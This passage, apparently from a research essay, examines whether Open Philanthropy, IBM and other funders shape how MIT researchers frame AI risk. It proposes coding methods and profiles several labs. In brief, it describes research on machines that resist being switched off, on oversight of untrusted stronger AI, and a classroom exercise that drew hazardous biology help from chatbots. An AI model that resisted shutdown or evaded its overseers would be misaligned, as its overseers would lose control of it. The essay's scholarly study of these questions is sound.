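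The keyword list supports the same conclusion. Only nine of the safety keywords in Roytburg and Miller's appendix are listed under catastrophic and existential outcomes, although a few others, such as "loss of control", would also qualify. The appendix prints 81 safety and 82 ethics keywords, not 114 and 102. The version published in July 2026 omits the appendix but links to their code and data.

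### A three-way score

A better score for MIT papers would measure three framings, based on the danger described rather than the word used. The coder reads an abstract one sentence at a time and notes what could go wrong according to each sentence. A sentence can add one point each for existential risk (X), trustworthy AI (T) and near-term harm (N), or no points if it only describes the method. Each framing's share is its points divided by the total, so the share for existential risk is X / (X + T + N).

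Coders give an abstract the label of whichever framing has more than half of its points, and label it "mixed" if none does, so one stray phrase can't turn a clear case into a mixed one. They label an abstract with no points "no danger stated" so that they don't have to guess at motives the authors never gave.

The three MIT abstracts scored here are examples that differ in useful ways, so they don't show how common each framing is at MIT.

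| Abstract | X | T | N | Largest share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Existential risk |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | 0 | 4 | 1 | 80% | Trustworthy AI |
| Kamachee and colleagues (four sentences) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100% | Near-term harm |

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) comes from Max Tegmark's group. Its opening sentence is about how to "control future superintelligent systems". Later sentences mention "untrusted stronger models" and report that oversight succeeds less often as the supervised system gets stronger. All three passages concern AI that is too capable for its overseers to control.

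This abstract also shows why the coder should read for meaning. It uses "trusted" twice, "untrusted" once and "superintelligent" once. A program that counted every form of "trust" as trustworthy AI and "superintelligent" as existential risk would score the abstract as 75 percent trustworthy AI and 25 percent existential risk.

The trustworthy-AI points for the abstract by Gourabathina and colleagues come from four sentences. In one, they ask about the models' reliability. In the others, they write that altered inputs make the models' errors more common, that the models are more sensitive than physicians to a patient's gender and tone, and that the models' advice can vary with clinically irrelevant changes in wording. The near-term point comes from the finding that models recommend unnecessary care more often than physicians do.

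Coders would disagree about whether the sentence about gender describes inconsistent answers from the system or possible discrimination against patients. If the sentence counts as near-term harm instead, the score becomes 60 percent trustworthy AI and 40 percent near-term harm. The label stays the same, but in a shorter abstract, reclassifying one sentence might change it.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other members of his alignment group co-wrote *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four scored sentences name nonconsensual sexual imagery, and two of those also name child sexual abuse material. The other says only that earlier patterns are recurring with video. Whether this counts as an MIT paper depends on the rule used, because one of its two joint first authors is at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and other authors are at Brown and Stanford. An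 investigator should set that rule in advance, for example by including papers whose first or last author works at MIT.

Roytburg and Miller's printed keywords would work better on the first of the three papers than on the other two. "Scalable oversight" appears three times in the first abstract, which would correctly classify the paper as pure safety. None of the keywords appears in the title or abstract of the clinical paper, so an exact search would drop it before the language model saw it. The list includes "deepfakes", but the third paper's title uses the singular, which an exact search would not match. Errors like these could exclude much of MIT's work on near-term harm.

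The three-way score has weaknesses too. It rests on a handful of sentences, so one coding decision can move a share by 20 points or more. It also ignores order, so a text like the Tegmark group's web page, which opens with loss of control, could still score mostly as trustworthy AI. Coders should also record which danger, if any, the authors present as their main reason for the work, and reread the abstract if this answer conflicts with the score.

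### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people read the same abstracts and often choose different labels, then any link between funder and framing may depend on who did the coding. The simplest check is the percentage of abstracts on which they agree. But coders who guessed would also agree sometimes, especially if they both used one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

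kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 100 abstracts. Each labels 40 as trustworthy AI, 40 as near-term harm and 20 as existential risk, and they agree on 80. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would be (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.36. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.69, which means the coders achieved 69 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

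A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On the scale Silva uses, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. Silva had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was at least a co-equal goal of each paper or only a side note. The models agreed on 85 percent of the papers, but kappa was only 0.46. They judged safety or ethics to be at least a co-equal goal in most papers, so they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance. The same could happen with a sample of MIT papers if nearly every abstract used trustworthy-AI language. An investigator should report both percent agreement and kappa, along with how often each coder used each label.

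Silva's result also shows that some features of a paper are harder to code than others. The same two models had a kappa of 0.91 on whether an abstract named Black communities, but did much worse on how central a concern was to the paper, which is closer to what a study of framing needs to measure.

Published kappas need checking. Roytburg and Miller had two people review 120 of the language model's decisions about which papers to keep, and report a kappa of 0.925. But the reviewers agreed on 111 papers, and 111 / 120 is 0.925, so the number appears to be plain agreement, not corrected for chance. If each reviewer had kept half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85. That is still high, but the test covered only whether a paper belonged in the collection, not whether its safety score was right.

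Discussion between coders can also inflate agreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how far papers in AI safety and AI ethics engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both, and they rated a subset themselves. Kappa between the humans and the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's reasons wherever the ratings differed and changed their own ratings if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The review may well have improved the labels, but only the first pair of kappas measures independent agreement. An MIT study should report that pair even if it uses the revised labels.

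### Hiding the funder's name

Coders should not know who funded a paper until they have finished labeling it. A coder who expects philanthropies worried about catastrophe to fund papers about catastrophe will tend to label ambiguous papers to fit that expectation, perhaps without noticing.

Seeing the funders could change a coder's labels a lot. Suppose 50 papers are funded by such a philanthropy and 50 by a defense agency. In each group, 10 abstracts are clearly about existential risk, 20 are clearly about trustworthy AI, and 20 could be either. A coder who always follows the stereotype will label the philanthropy's 20 ambiguous abstracts as existential risk and the agency's 20 as trustworthy AI. The coder will then report existential risk in 60 percent of the philanthropy's papers and 20 percent of the agency's, even though the two groups have the same mix of abstracts.

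Kappa would not reveal the problem, because two coders with the same stereotype would agree on every doubtful paper and their kappa would go up.

To hide the funder from the coders, one person removes the authors' names, affiliations and any mention of grants, gives each abstract a number, and keeps the key. The coders read the abstracts in random order. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labeled the risks that papers address, the coder saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, with the list of categories shuffled each time.

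The funding source also needs to be hidden from language models that classify papers. For their ratings of engagement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave the model the full text of nearly every paper. That was reasonable for their question, but a full text often includes the funding acknowledgement, which would reveal the funder. Removing the acknowledgement may not be enough, since a well-known paper may have been in a model's training data, and a human coder may recognize it. Human coders can mark the papers they recognize, and the investigator can check whether the result holds without those papers.

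The people who design the categories can also have expectations, so they should settle the coding rules before they look at any funding data. Silva's paper has a strong thesis about the AI safety field, but it also lists the results that would have counted against each of its expectations. An MIT study could likewise state, before anyone learns which funder supported which paper, how small a difference between funders would count as no link.

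## MIT groups funded by catastrophic-risk philanthropy

The MIT group with the most publicly recorded funding from Open Philanthropy writes mainly about economics, which fits poorly with the simple claim that a donor worried about human extinction gets papers about human extinction. Four other groups have received money from Open Philanthropy or similar donors. The leaders of three were warning about catastrophe, or studying how to keep AI under control, years before the known grants to their MIT groups. The leader of the fourth wrote about unreliable image classifiers before his grant and about a closely related topic during it.

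### FutureTech

Neil Thompson's FutureTech received all four grants that Open Philanthropy lists as "AI Trends and Impacts Research", although his name does not appear in the grant titles.

| Awarded | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | Grant for specific projects |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | Grant over four years, to hire staff and expand the lab |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | Grant over four years |
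| 2025 | $3,600,000 | Gift |

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIT FutureTech total about $20.3 million. According to Thompson's profile at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the group has raised "over $25M" since 2019, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied as much as four-fifths of that. The group also lists the National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, the Air Force accelerator and Lincoln Laboratory as funders.

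Open Philanthropy files all four awards under potential risks from advanced AI, but it describes the work as modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing. The projects it named for the first grant were finding out how better algorithms affect economic growth, collecting data on how much computing power machine learning uses, and estimating what deep learning projects cost. All of this would be useful to a donor who wants to know how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and also to an economist who has never thought about that question.

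At the time, the group described its work in economic terms. The announcement of the 2022 grant, MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*, mentions risks only once, as risks to "our ability to sustain economic growth". It traces the project to Thompson's work on the end of Moore's law, the decades-long trend for chips to hold twice as many transistors every couple of years. None of the three framings fits this well. Most of the group's money came from a donor worried about catastrophe, so a guess based on that alone would have been wrong.

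Some people in the donor's own community found the grants puzzling. In July 2024 a forum user, defun (2024), added up the first three awards in *Thoughts on this $16.7M "AI safety" grant?* and asked why Open Philanthropy thought the research was a good use of its money. Peter Slattery, who works at FutureTech, replied that the grants paid for research on trends in computing, which matters for AI safety only indirectly, and so were not AI safety grants. He added that Open Philanthropy had not funded the two papers the post criticized, and that much of the work it had funded was still to come. defun answered that the label was fair because the money came from a program on the risks of advanced AI.

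Open Philanthropy funded Thompson's research because of AI risk, so the grants were safety grants in that sense, but Thompson's papers mostly gave other reasons for doing the research.

Slattery also wrote in that discussion that many of the lab's new projects, which he could not yet discuss, seemed important, giving as an example that they responded to requests from funders. He did not name the funders or projects, but his remark is the closest thing to direct evidence of sponsor influence in FutureTech's case, and it came from someone who was defending the lab.

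A month later the group released the AI Risk Repository, a database of the risks that other people have described. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had registered their plan and run their main search for *The AI Risk Repository* in April, three months before the forum post, so the project predates that criticism of FutureTech. The repository began with about 700 risks, and the version published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 had 1,725, taken from 74 documents.

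The database covers far more than catastrophe. It sorts risks into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into 24 subdomains, three of which are plainly about catastrophe: weapons and mass harm, AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, and AI with dangerous capabilities. A few others, such as reckless competition between developers, could lead to one. The paper's summary names only four specific dangers, all in one sentence: discrimination, privacy violations, misinformation and weapons development. On the three-way score, that is one point for near-term harm and, if weapons development counts as a catastrophe, one for existential risk, so the label is "mixed" at most.

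The way the team built the categories is also evidence against the idea that they simply reflect the funder's concerns. The team started from an existing list of six areas of harm from language models, none of which covered systems that escape human control. They tried to fit the collected risks into this list and changed it where risks didn't fit. The most common risks that didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and failures of governance. The first of these became the seventh domain, which includes both misaligned AI and software that is merely unreliable or hard to explain, so the number of entries in it is not a count of existential risks.

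A community's interests could also have subtly influenced which documents were included, since 40 of the 74 came from recommendations by experts, authors and the public, not from the database search or from following citations. Every document had to meet the same criteria, but people recommend what they know, and those who know a project funded by Open Philanthropy may be unusually familiar with writing about catastrophe. One of the ten authors works at the Future of Life Institute, and another, Stephen Casper, has co-written papers with Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group. Because the data are public, anyone could test for this influence by comparing the recommended documents with those the search found.

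The published paper acknowledges Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and states that the funder had no role in the design, collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. There is no reason to doubt this, but the statement does not cover the choice to build a database of AI risks, which is the decision a funder's request would have affected.

FutureTech's staff did change. The 2022 grant was for hiring, and the group went from modeling the economics of computing to having a whole team on AI risk. This could have happened without Thompson changing his views. But ChatGPT was also released between the grant and the repository, and a lab that studies AI trends might have taken up AI risk then regardless of who funded it.

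Most of the group's work is still economic. Of eight papers from March to June 2026 on Thompson's profile, two are about AI risk in general, namely the repository and the survey of 272 experts described earlier. A third is about lost jobs, and the rest deal with topics such as the progress of graphics chips and how far firms should automate a task. Similarly, two of the 14 positions advertised in MIT FutureTech's *Opportunities at FutureTech* are in the AI Risk Initiative. A third, for a postdoctoral researcher, includes the question of whether anyone can predict that a system is safe before training it.

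### Madry's robustness research

Open Philanthropy gave MIT $1,430,000 over three years for Aleksander Madry's research on what Open Philanthropy called "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". The award probably dates from late 2020 or 2021, since it appears between entries from November 2020 and November 2021 in the donor's list. MIT staff reviewed the description before Open Philanthropy published it, so someone at the university accepted the phrase.

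Madry had already worked on the subject for years, with different funders and for different stated reasons. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures so that such pictures fool them less often. The introduction motivates this with systems whose security matters, such as self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, which is purely a trustworthy-AI framing. The National Science Foundation, Google and the Sloan Foundation supported Madry's part in the work.

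The same three funders supported Madry the next year, when *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that a classifier can need much more training data to resist such attacks than to do well on ordinary pictures. The danger was again a confident wrong answer. So Madry was doing this research at least three years before Open Philanthropy made its grant and described the work as AI safety.

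Assigning each paper a single funder can mislead, because coauthors may have different sponsors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 published defenses against altered inputs. Madry thanked the National Science Foundation and DARPA. Florian Tramèr thanked Swiss and American science agencies, and Open Philanthropy for a gift. Google supported Nicholas Carlini, and the German government and IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, supported Wieland Brendel. The four coauthors are unlikely to have written their introduction to please all of these sponsors.

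The acknowledgement mentions both Open Philanthropy and Mądry, but the gift was Tramèr's. Someone searching carelessly would also count this as a paper by Mądry with Open Philanthropy money. A search for "Madry", without the "ą", might miss the paper altogether.

The best comparison from the grant's three-year term is *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), from Madry's group. The earlier problem was that small changes to a picture can fool a classifier. Here the researchers use small changes as a defense, adding them to a person's photograph to stop an AI image editor from altering it convincingly. Faked pictures of real people are a near-term harm, so this would be an odd result if the donor's interest in catastrophe had influenced the group.

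These few papers can't rule out a change elsewhere in the group's work. They show that Open Philanthropy could fund robustness research as a form of AI safety while the researchers kept giving the usual computer science reasons for doing it.

### Hadfield-Menell's alignment work

Dylan Hadfield-Menell had chosen his research subject before he joined MIT in 2021. His doctoral advisers at the University of California, Berkeley, included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist well known for warning about AI that nobody can control. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with Russell and other colleagues, describes the relation between a person and a machine as a game in which both are scored on how well the person's goals are met, but only the person knows those goals. The machine has to learn them by watching and helping the person.

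The same group's next paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, from the same year, examines when a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to allow it, because a sensible person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the machine was about to do something unwanted. A machine certain of its goal has no such reason. The paper models one robot and one human, but the danger it addresses is loss of control.

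These papers came out about six years before his first known award from Open Philanthropy at MIT. Open Philanthropy invited applications for research on alignment and in April 2022 recommended a total of $14,459,002. The list of recipients, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, includes Hadfield-Menell under "Truthful and honest AI" but gives no individual amounts. An even split among the 24 people named would be about $600,000 each, but nothing suggests that the split was even, so that figure isn't reliable enough to record in a database.

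An open call like this one lets the sponsor and the applicant choose each other. Open Philanthropy chose the research directions, so it had some say over the topic. Hadfield-Menell had been writing about alignment since graduate school, so he could apply without changing his research much.

His Berkeley papers are an imperfect baseline for how he wrote before he had funding from donors worried about catastrophe, because Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016, is itself an Open Philanthropy grantee, as Open Philanthropy notes in a call for course proposals. A student can absorb a way of describing AI risk at a center that such donors help fund, then bring it to a university where the first grant appears to come years after the framing. For a researcher of his generation, the baseline should predate any such grant to the people who trained him, but for many researchers that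 date is hard to find or doesn't exist.

The later awards are smaller or less specific. Open Philanthropy recommended $30,000 over three years to support Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group, after an award in March 2024. At $10,000 a year, this would pay for some travel and computing but not a student. The money went through a nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A coder who relied on the nonprofit's name might mislabel the group, whose description lists only value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Hadfield-Menell has also held an early-career fellowship in Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program.

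The group has recently written few papers about extinction, although catastrophic-risk philanthropies fund it. Its 2025 work includes the paper on deepfake abuse that scored as pure near-term harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, came out the same year and covers models that anyone can download, alter and pass on, so nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. These models raise both near-term and catastrophic concerns. A person can strip the safeguards from one to make abusive images or, in principle, to get help with a weapon, and the technical problem of preventing either is much the same.

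Hadfield-Menell's case runs counter to the usual accusation about such funding. He first studied machines that won't let themselves be switched off, then received money from donors who worry about that problem. His group now publishes on a wider range of harms, including some that are already happening.

### Tegmark's warnings and his papers

Max Tegmark's worry about AI predates the grants to his MIT group. In 2014, the year he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, he, Stephen Hawking, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek argued in the article *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last. His group's largest known grant from a catastrophic-risk donor, the $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, came nine years later.

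Those dates don't settle how Tegmark's papers frame AI risk, because he warned the public about extinction for years and still wrote research papers that never mention it. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020) describes a program that finds the equation that produced a table of numbers. Its abstract presents this as a challenge for physics and AI and mentions no danger, so it would get no points on the three-way score.

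By 2023 this had changed. That September, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems*, which proposes that people keep control of very capable AI by demanding mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. The paper on overseeing superintelligent systems, which scored 100 percent existential risk, followed two years later. If we compare only the research papers from before and after Tallinn's grant, the framing changes sharply, at about the time we would expect if the sponsor had influenced it.

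The public record makes that reading hard to accept. Tegmark had already voiced the worry in 2014, and around 2023 he began to include it in his technical work. In 2023 his own institute also published the open letter calling for a pause, so public events could explain the change as well as money could. Still, a physicist may find it easier to write about superintelligence in a research paper once someone is willing to pay for the work, and the dates don't rule that out.

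Tegmark's institute also funds other researchers, so he has helped decide which views get funded. If his framing matches his funders', that may be partly because he influenced them.

### Esvelt and the classroom exercise

Kevin Esvelt first became known in 2014, when he and his colleagues proposed using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to spread a genetic change through a whole wild population and called for public discussion and regulation before anyone tried it. In his 2018 paper *Inoculating Science against Potential Pandemics and Information Hazards*, he argued that some research meant to prevent pandemics could help a person start one.

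Esvelt has had more than one kind of funder. DARPA paid for some of his group's work on controlling gene editing under a program announced in 2017. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that compiles grant records, lists a grant of $2,648,881 from Open Philanthropy to the MIT Media Lab for biosecurity research in December 2022. The entry doesn't name Esvelt, though his group is the obvious recipient at the Media Lab. Either way, he feared engineered pandemics before that grant, and the idea that chatbots might help cause one came after it.

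The idea reached a wide audience in June 2023 through *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, with Esvelt as senior author). Students without scientific training in an MIT course spent an hour asking chatbots for help that an attacker might want. Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots gave them a good deal of it, and concluded that such systems could make dangerous knowledge accessible to many more people.

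This was a weak experiment. No comparison group tried the same task with an ordinary search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The students also did not try to carry out anything they had been told, so we do not know whether a novice could have used the information.

That November, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn added funding to the complaint. *Propaganda or Science?* examined the evidence a policy paper had cited for restricting open models because of biological risk. 1a3orn found that much of it traced back to this one exercise, and that almost all of the papers 1a3orn judged bad had Open Philanthropy funding. The post's harshest charge was that such research would give the same answer whatever the facts were.

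1a3orn's argument about citations is stronger than the one about funding. Five papers that all rest on one classroom exercise are one piece of evidence, whoever funded them. But few other donors were funding research on chatbots and pandemics in 2023, so most papers on the subject, good or bad, probably had the same sponsor. To show that the money made the research worse, 1a3orn would have needed papers on the same question with different funding, and there were hardly any. In defense of Esvelt and his students, a demonstration can justify a warning before anyone has measured the size of the danger, provided that others don't cite it as the measurement.

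Critics had asked for a controlled trial that could come out either way, and Hong and colleagues (2026) have since run one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This doesn't refute the classroom exercise, which was about getting information rather than bench work, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. But so far the trial gives less support to the alarm than the exercise seemed to.

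### Courses on subjects the donor chose

Open Philanthropy was paying the journalist Michael Specter, who co-wrote the paper on the classroom exercise, to teach at MIT. That connects it to the exercise more closely than a grant to Esvelt's lab would.

Open Philanthropy had invited academics worldwide to apply for money to develop university courses. This is the clearest case at MIT of a sponsor setting a topic, because Open Philanthropy published a list of the topics it wanted, including AI alignment, the long-run effects of AI, biological catastrophe, global catastrophic risks in general, effective altruism (using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (the view that the long-term consequences of our actions should weigh heavily in present decisions). Applicants could also propose other topics related to the same concerns.

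Specter received three awards totaling $255,000. Open Philanthropy gave $85,000 in November 2021 for Specter to co-teach a course with Esvelt and develop a seminar for the science journalists who spend a year at MIT as Knight fellows (*Michael Specter — Course Development Support*). It gave another $110,000 in September 2022 to teach the same two courses (*Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT*). A third award, of $60,000, followed in September 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Michael Specter — Existential Risk Courses at MIT (2023)*. Only the first award names MIT as the recipient organization, so a search by university would find a third of the money.

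When Open Philanthropy described the courses for its first award, in 2021, it didn't mention existential risk, but for the second, in 2022, it called the same courses "related to existential risks". The change could reflect what Specter taught or only how someone at Open Philanthropy summarized it. The syllabus and final exam would be better evidence, and Open Philanthropy asked grantees to send it both, along with student evaluations and enrollment figures.

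Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would not hold them to the details of their outlines, but that "we obviously would want you to stick to the proposed topic". It also said it would be excited to fund people with critical perspectives. Its stated terms therefore restricted the topic but not the conclusions. A professor who dismissed existential risk could have applied to teach a course arguing that position, though it seems unlikely that many did.

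Even here, the donor was partly choosing people who already agreed with it. The call lists another of Esvelt's courses, "The Great Problems", among existing courses that Open Philanthropy had not funded but would have been excited to fund. The awards probably changed how much such teaching MIT offered and whether a well-known journalist took part in it.

Open Philanthropy's 2022 award covered the academic year in which the students questioned their chatbots, and their course was very probably one of the two it paid for. In that case, 1a3orn's complaint about one funder's circle was more accurate than the grants to research groups would suggest. But Open Philanthropy made the award two months before ChatGPT came out, so it is unlikely to have anticipated an exercise like this one. It funded teaching about catastrophe, and the teachers applied the subject to chatbots, the most striking new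 technology of the year.

The program also gave a grant to Michael Noetel, the corresponding author of the AI Risk Repository, for an online course on effective altruism. An investigator who recorded only research grants would miss this second tie between the repository and its sponsor.

### Student groups

Open Philanthropy's money has reached MIT students more directly through a club, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). *About MAIA* describes the group as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". The club began in 2022, acknowledges funding from Coefficient Giving, and has Tegmark as its faculty adviser. Its front page describes the aim more mildly, as reducing risks from advanced AI, so even a group founded on a fear of extinction varies its wording.

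The money goes to the club's parent organization, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Besides the $612,470 already mentioned, Open Philanthropy recommended $143,751 for the club's office space, bringing the total for MIT's club alone to about $756,000. In October 2024 it added $1,170,000 for the MIT club and its Harvard counterpart together, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*. Another Open Philanthropy grant of $387,741 paid for outreach that included both clubs. Nobody has published how the two clubs divided these last two grants, which total about $1.56 million.

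These sums are unusually large for a student organization. They pay for offices open to members day and night, free food, and an eight-week introductory program that requires no background in AI. The club reports more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni.

Students who join a club for people worried about extinction are presumably already worried, or at least curious, so their later papers can't show that the club persuaded them. The introductory program would be better to study because it takes beginners. If the club kept a list of rejected applicants, someone could compare what admitted and rejected applicants went on to study. This would be imperfect, since the club presumably picks the keenest applicants, but it would be closer to an experiment than any comparison available for the professors.

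Some of these students go on to work in the research groups described above. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists seven current or former contributors who came to it as fellows, assistants or volunteers from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and one of the club's organizers has worked there as an undergraduate. None of them would appear in a record of grants to FutureTech. A paper from the initiative may therefore depend on two Open Philanthropy grants, the one named in its acknowledgement and an earlier one that helped a co-author take up the subject.

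## MIT groups with corporate sponsors

IBM is more closely involved in the MIT research it pays for than Open Philanthropy seems to have been in any of its grants. IBM's employees propose projects, work on them and co-write the papers. If sponsors change how MIT researchers describe the dangers of AI, the lab IBM funds at MIT is a good place to look for that effect. But much of the lab's work may not mention any danger. The best-known study of company money in computer science departments, including MIT's, counted the researchers who had taken the money but did not examine what they wrote.

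### How the MIT-IBM lab works

In 2017, IBM committed $240 million over ten years to the new MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. That averages $24 million a year, or about 15 percent of what companies spent on sponsored research on MIT's campus in fiscal 2025. The lab's actual share is smaller because the money also supports IBM's own scientists.

MIT's *Reports to the President 2020–2021* (2021) counted more than 100 MIT principal investigators and 60 IBM researchers in the MIT-IBM lab, who had written over 130 papers together. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab says that by 2026 it had funded over 210 projects involving more than 150 MIT faculty members, and that member companies had put 54 of its innovations to use.

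IBM helps choose research topics at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. When the lab started, IBM and MIT planned a joint call for proposals, open to scientists from both. In the lab's *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2022), its two directors, one from each institution, also mention "corporate-directed work". Since April 2026, each of the lab's three research areas has had one leader from MIT and one from IBM.

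Other companies can join the lab as members. According to an announcement reproduced on LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organizations, new members can select projects from the lab's portfolio, send a scholar to work alongside IBM, and comment on proposals before the lab funds them. One member wanted AI to monitor the quality of concrete. Another, the financial data company Refinitiv, wanted projects that would be valuable to its customers. Companies can therefore openly influence what the lab studies, though papers on topics like concrete may not discuss the dangers of AI much.

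The terms on publication look fairly ordinary. MIT and IBM jointly own the lab's intellectual property, IBM has an option to use it, and both said at the launch that they hoped to publish the research, according to CIOL's *IBM and MIT team up for a new joint AI lab*. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Inside the lab* puts the number of published papers at over 1,600. This makes it unlikely that IBM routinely blocks publication, but the count doesn't include any projects that researchers never proposed because they didn't expect IBM to like them.

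Joint authorship complicates the idea of sponsor influence. A professor funded by Open Philanthropy still writes the paper's introduction, but when an IBM employee is a coauthor, that employee may have written the sentence about risk without anyone at MIT changing their wording to please the sponsor. An investigator should therefore separate papers with IBM coauthors from those that MIT researchers wrote alone with the lab's money. If only the coauthored papers used IBM's language, it probably came from the coauthors rather than the funding.

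Company employees may not be free to choose their words, either. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) reports that Google expanded its review of papers on "sensitive topics" and told its researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". An academic whose co-authors work under such instructions could end up with a milder paper without ever hearing from the company's reviewers. This is one of the few documented cases of a company telling researchers how a paper should sound, though it isn't evidence about IBM's practice.

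Some of the lab's researchers may have few papers from before their first IBM grant, which would make it hard to compare their work before and after. MIT reported in March 2026 that the lab had helped a group of faculty members set up their research teams early in their careers.

### From "ethical" to "trust"

The lab's stated purpose has changed since 2017. The lab began with four research areas, one of which was how AI would affect society. In its launch release, quoted in IBTimes UK's *IBM and MIT announce $240m AI lab for advance research in cybersecurity*, MIT promised that the lab's scientists would "foster an adherence to the ethical application of AI". The renewed lab's three areas are AI, algorithms and quantum computing. In their joint announcement, the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM describe AI for businesses in settings "where reliability, transparency, and trust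 are essential".

The effect of AI on society is no longer a separate research area, and the vocabulary of trustworthy AI has replaced the word "ethical". Individual projects may still deal with discrimination or job loss, but researchers who want to study such harms now have to fit them into a program that doesn't mention them.

MIT and IBM wrote the announcement together, so it can't show whether MIT picked up the word "trust" from IBM. IBM has also used terms other than trust. In September 2018, some months after the Media Lab's *Gender Shades* study tested IBM's face-analysis software, IBM released a tool called AI Fairness 360 to find "unwanted bias" in data and models. A writer who discusses bias may be concerned about the person who doesn't get the loan, which is the near-term-harm framing, or about a bank whose software doesn't work properly, which is the trustworthy-AI framing. IBM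 sells to banks, so it has reason to use both.

The lab largely leaves existential risk out of its account of itself, and its page on its first decade suggests a reason. There, the lab distinguishes narrow systems that do one task, "broad" systems that move between tasks, and general AI capable of complex reasoning and full autonomy. It calls the estimate that general AI could arrive around 2050 "little more than guesswork" and says it is concentrating on broad AI. People who see general AI as remote have little reason to begin a paper with humanity losing control of it. They may also be the people most likely to want to work with IBM, so the lab's work could largely leave out existential risk without IBM asking for that.

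Three headlines from July to September 2026 on the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's page *AI, algorithms, and quantum for real-world impact* announce specific research results. One is about making minimally invasive surgery safer and more precise, one about making robots faster by helping them plan ahead, and one about turning flat designs into 3D models. Only the surgery headline implies a danger. The other two would count as "no danger stated" on the three-way score.

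Headlines are weaker evidence than abstracts because MIT's news office wrote them and the lab chose which to feature. But they raise the possibility that company money predicts whether a paper mentions danger better than it predicts which danger the paper mentions. An investigator could easily miss this by discarding papers that mention no danger before comparing funders. Suppose that of 100 IBM-funded papers, 80 mention no danger, 16 fall under trustworthy AI and 4 under near-term harm. Of 100 papers funded by the National Science Foundation, 20 mention no danger, 64 fall under trustworthy AI and 16 under near-term harm. Among the papers that mention a danger, the split is 80 percent to 20 percent for both funders. The investigator would report no difference, even though the IBM-funded papers were four times as likely to mention no danger.

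MIT's newer Generative AI Impact Consortium also has company members, but its purpose is less specific than the IBM lab's. The joint announcement says only that MIT's president launched it, along with a quantum initiative, to help solve serious global challenges. That goal doesn't direct researchers toward any of the three framings.

### The Grey Hoodie study

The figures usually cited on company money in AI ethics come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for scientists who would testify against limits on secondhand smoke. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, was at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla was at Harvard Medical School.

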